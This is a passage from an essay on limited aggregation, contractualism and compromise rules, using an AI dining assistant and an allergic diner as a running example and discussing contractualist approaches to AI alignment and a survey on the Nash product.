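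Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough to count against a more serious one by imagining being the person who has it and caring about oneself as much as morality allows. The claim counts if that person could still put it first. Someone may use their own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic instead of saving a stranger's life, but not to avoid a headache. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh preventing a death, but preventing any number of headaches cannot. Kamm is stricter and holds that even paraplegia isn't always serious enough to compete with death.

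At the shared table, nobody could decently insist on a tastier dish that would give someone else an allergic reaction. The nut dish therefore loses to both others, however large the party. Nobody's health is at stake in the choice between the meat dish and the plain one, so everyone's claim counts. With the plain dish, the six meat-eaters lose 4 points each, or 24 in total, while the three vegetarians gain 4 each and the allergic diner gains 1, or 13 in total. Limited aggregation therefore favors the meat dish, unless the vegetarians' low starting point makes their claims count nearly twice as much.

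| Approach | Nut or plain? | Meat or plain? | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Nut | Meat | Nut |
| Satisfy the strongest single claim | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Limited aggregation | Plain | Meat | Meat |

(When only the strongest claim matters, the plain dish beats meat because a vegetarian and a meat-eater each have 4 points at stake, but the vegetarian would otherwise be worse off.)

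This protection works only if the assistant knows that the 0 stands for an allergy. If it used the ratings alone, it would count ordering nuts instead of meat as a loss of 5 points for the diner and a gain of 7 for each vegetarian.

Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people in which 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh saving a life but preventing headaches never could. Another 31% thought that neither could, and 4% thought that both could. Most of those invited were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence about the general public. Voorhoeve also cites the public outrage in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness put tooth capping above surgery for life-threatening appendicitis.

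The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems routinely treat minor ailments with money that could save lives, and that few people protest. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become dangerous, and that taxpayers may contribute more to a system that also covers their colds, in which case treating colds doesn't take money away from saving lives.

### Choices that change when options are added

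Limited aggregation can produce a circular ranking when there are more than two options. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, considers a choice between saving one life, preventing 100 serious injuries and preventing a million headaches. Suppose injuries are serious enough to be weighed against a death, and headaches are serious enough to be weighed against injuries but not against a death. Then the 100 injuries outweigh the life, the million headaches outweigh the injuries, and the life takes priority over the headaches.

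Voorhoeve avoids the circle by comparing every claim with the strongest competing claim among all the options. While the life can be saved, the headaches don't count, and we should prevent the injuries. If saving the life becomes impossible, the headaches count again and we should prevent them instead. The choice between injuries and headaches therefore depends on whether we could save the life, even though we would not choose to save it.

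In reply, Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. Suppose you have a spare room and may either keep it empty or take in an asylum seeker. Then a friend you once promised the room to asks for it. You may no longer keep the room empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker, even though your friend doesn't get it in either case. The comparison shows that an option we don't choose can sometimes make another one wrong.

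Voorhoeve's method is less convincing in another of Mann's examples, where the options are to save one life, to prevent 1,000 serious injuries, or to prevent 999 serious injuries and a million headaches. The method ignores the headaches and prevents the 1,000 injuries. But the 999 injuries outweigh the life even without the headaches, so ignoring the headaches doesn't help the dying person. Mann would let the headaches count against the thousandth injury but not against the life. This gives a more sensible answer here, but it needs another rule for cases where every option loses to some other option.

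Tomlin found a problem that arises with only two options. Suppose we can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten together have the stronger claim. In a variant of Tomlin's example, we then add 100 people facing mild impairment to each side. Claims against mild impairment count when weighed against severe impairment, but not against death, so only the 100 on the dying person's side count. If ten of their claims outweigh one claim against severe impairment, we must now save the dying person's side, although we added the same number of people to both sides. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends limited aggregation against a related objection about adding people to competing groups.

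These objections don't apply to the case of the allergic diner, whose claim is much stronger than anyone else's. But a housing or healthcare assistant that compares large groups with mixed needs would face them often.

### Small risks of grave harm

Suppose a chatbot recommends a peanut sauce to a million people without asking about allergies, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of dying from it. People often accept risks this small for a small benefit. If complaints depend on the risk each person faces before dinner, everyone could accept the recommendation, although about ten people are likely to die.

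If complaints depend on what actually happens, anyone who dies from eating the sauce has a complaint that outweighs anyone else's interest in a tasty dinner, so the chatbot must not recommend it. But the same reasoning would forbid driving to restaurants, since some drivers will kill somebody on the way.

Discounting by probability causes another problem when some people face a risk and someone else faces a certain harm. Suppose we can either protect 10,000 people from a one in 1,000 risk of death or save one person who will otherwise lose a leg. If we discount by probability, none of the 10,000 has a complaint as strong as that person's, so we should save the leg, and about ten people will die. Tomlin notes that the philosopher Michael Otsuka appeals to Kamm's principle to argue against adding up low risks of death in such cases. We would save the ten if we added up the risks, but a contractualist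 who allows this must explain why we can't add up the viewers' disappointment in Jones's case.

The chatbot can avoid most of this difficulty by asking about allergies first. The question takes a few seconds, and nobody could reasonably object to it.

### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply contractualism to AI alignment. They treat the preferences that a training method collects as different from people's welfare and from their overall judgement of what is good. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That is evidence about their enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether the model should generate the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that respect for copyright holders' claims could justify giving them a veto.

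Judgements of harm raise the same problem. If most annotators don't notice some form of discrimination, a model that learns from the majority will probably cause harm. Developers could instead ask the people most exposed to the harm, who also tend to know more about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as information about what matters. They see the rule that combines preferences in training as only a tool, which developers should judge by its results.

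They also argue that RLHF already does something different from what its name suggests. Its annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which response they would like for themselves. The aim should therefore be to meet the standards that suit a system's role. They propose four for a general-purpose assistant:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants.
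- It helps people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best.
- It respects a person's values, and lets them change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

Other systems need different standards. A driverless car, for instance, should follow the rules of the road. The people affected should negotiate these standards, and each should receive a justification they could not reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on a limited set of norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. A standard for dining assistants might require them to ask about allergies and never recommend a shared dish that would make someone in the group ill. Anyone could accept this standard without deciding how many people would have to enjoy a dish to outweigh one person's allergic reaction.

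Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest separate systems for people who can't agree, provided that each system has little effect on outsiders. Developers could also use standards that people *would* agree on. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that a procedure based on impartial deliberation could help identify them.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, likewise reject two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both goals give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and don't adequately address the need to justify its conduct to the people it affects. If the assistant followed its user's intentions, a vegetarian user could order nuts for everyone. According to the University of Oxford's summary of a talk on this work, the alternative is to align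 AI with principles that result from fair processes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focus on fitting standards to a system's role, while Gabriel and Keeling put more emphasis on how people arrive at the principles.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also favours principles that come from fair public deliberation and people actively endorse, and expects them to vary somewhat with local customs. It acknowledges that developers' early design choices still matter a great deal, but mentions efforts to collect principles from representative samples of the public and from the communities most affected.

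### Aggregation within the negotiation

A critic can reply that negotiating standards doesn't solve the problem, since people will disagree about standards as they do about dishes. If a majority decides, a minority can lose again. If everyone has a veto, one stubborn person can block every standard. And if developers rely on what people would agree to, someone has to judge how much each person could reasonably be asked to give up.

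The reply is right that a negotiation needs some rule for ending disagreements, but settling a general standard in advance may still help. When ten people vote on tonight's dish, nine know they have no allergy, but any of them might develop one, or have a child with one, in the years that a standard for how assistants treat medical needs would apply. Such a standard gives less protection to people whose disadvantage the majority will never share, such as the flat-hunter with a foreign name.

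A minority's protection therefore depends on which reasons count in the negotiation. In contractarianism, a rival to contractualism that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, people bargain for their own advantage, so someone with nothing to offer may get very little. Contractualists instead require people to justify their demands to one another, and landlords could not justify rejecting someone for their name. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "contractualist" broadly enough to cover both approaches, although they favour the second, more demanding one. Developers who adopt the proposal will have to choose between them, because a fair bargain between self-interested parties may still leave out the people who most need protection.

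### Which compromises people endorse

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum rule with a rule from bargaining theory, the Nash product. It multiplies people's outcomes and, for groups of equal size, is the same as the product rule at the shared table. American adults imagined that a health department was considering three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and chose "the best compromise". The proposals shortened waiting or travel times, reduced costs or lengthened lives. In one scenario, they saved each member of the groups these amounts on a medical visit:

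| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum rule selects proposal two, and the Nash product selects proposal three. Some participants also saw charts. In the area chart, the sum rule's choice covered the largest area, and in the volume chart, the Nash product's choice filled the largest box. The next table shows what people chose when the two rules disagreed, with 216 answers in each row.

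| Charts shown | Nash product's choice | Sum rule's choice | Remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

The charts' design doesn't explain the Nash product's lead, because the Nash product did best with the area chart, which should have helped the sum rule. Participants found the bare numbers hard to use. When both rules selected the same proposal, only 42% of participants chose it without a chart, compared with 64 to 76% with one. Participants also preferred the Nash product's choices to those of the least-misery rule and of a sum rule with a penalty for inequality.

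This is good evidence that Americans don't regard the largest total as the obvious compromise, but weaker evidence about what a system should recommend, because even a large majority for the Nash product would only show that the rule is popular. The word "compromise" also suggests that everyone should get something, and people might have answered differently if asked which proposal was right. They were also dividing benefits among imaginary groups, with nothing at stake for themselves.

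The choice between these two rules may also matter less often than the experiment suggests, because Moore and colleagues selected scenarios in which the rules gave different results. In three existing datasets, including one from the Moral Machine, the results differed in only about 0.7 to 1.5% of cases.

Moore and colleagues call the Nash product contractualist because it comes from a theory of how people reach agreement, but it still lets many small gains outweigh one grave loss. Suppose one person's welfare falls from 100 to 1 while the welfare of 233 others rises from 50 to 51 each. The loss divides the product by 100, but each gain multiplies it by 1.02, so the product rises overall. The rule that most participants preferred would therefore leave Jones in the transmitter room if enough people were watching the match.
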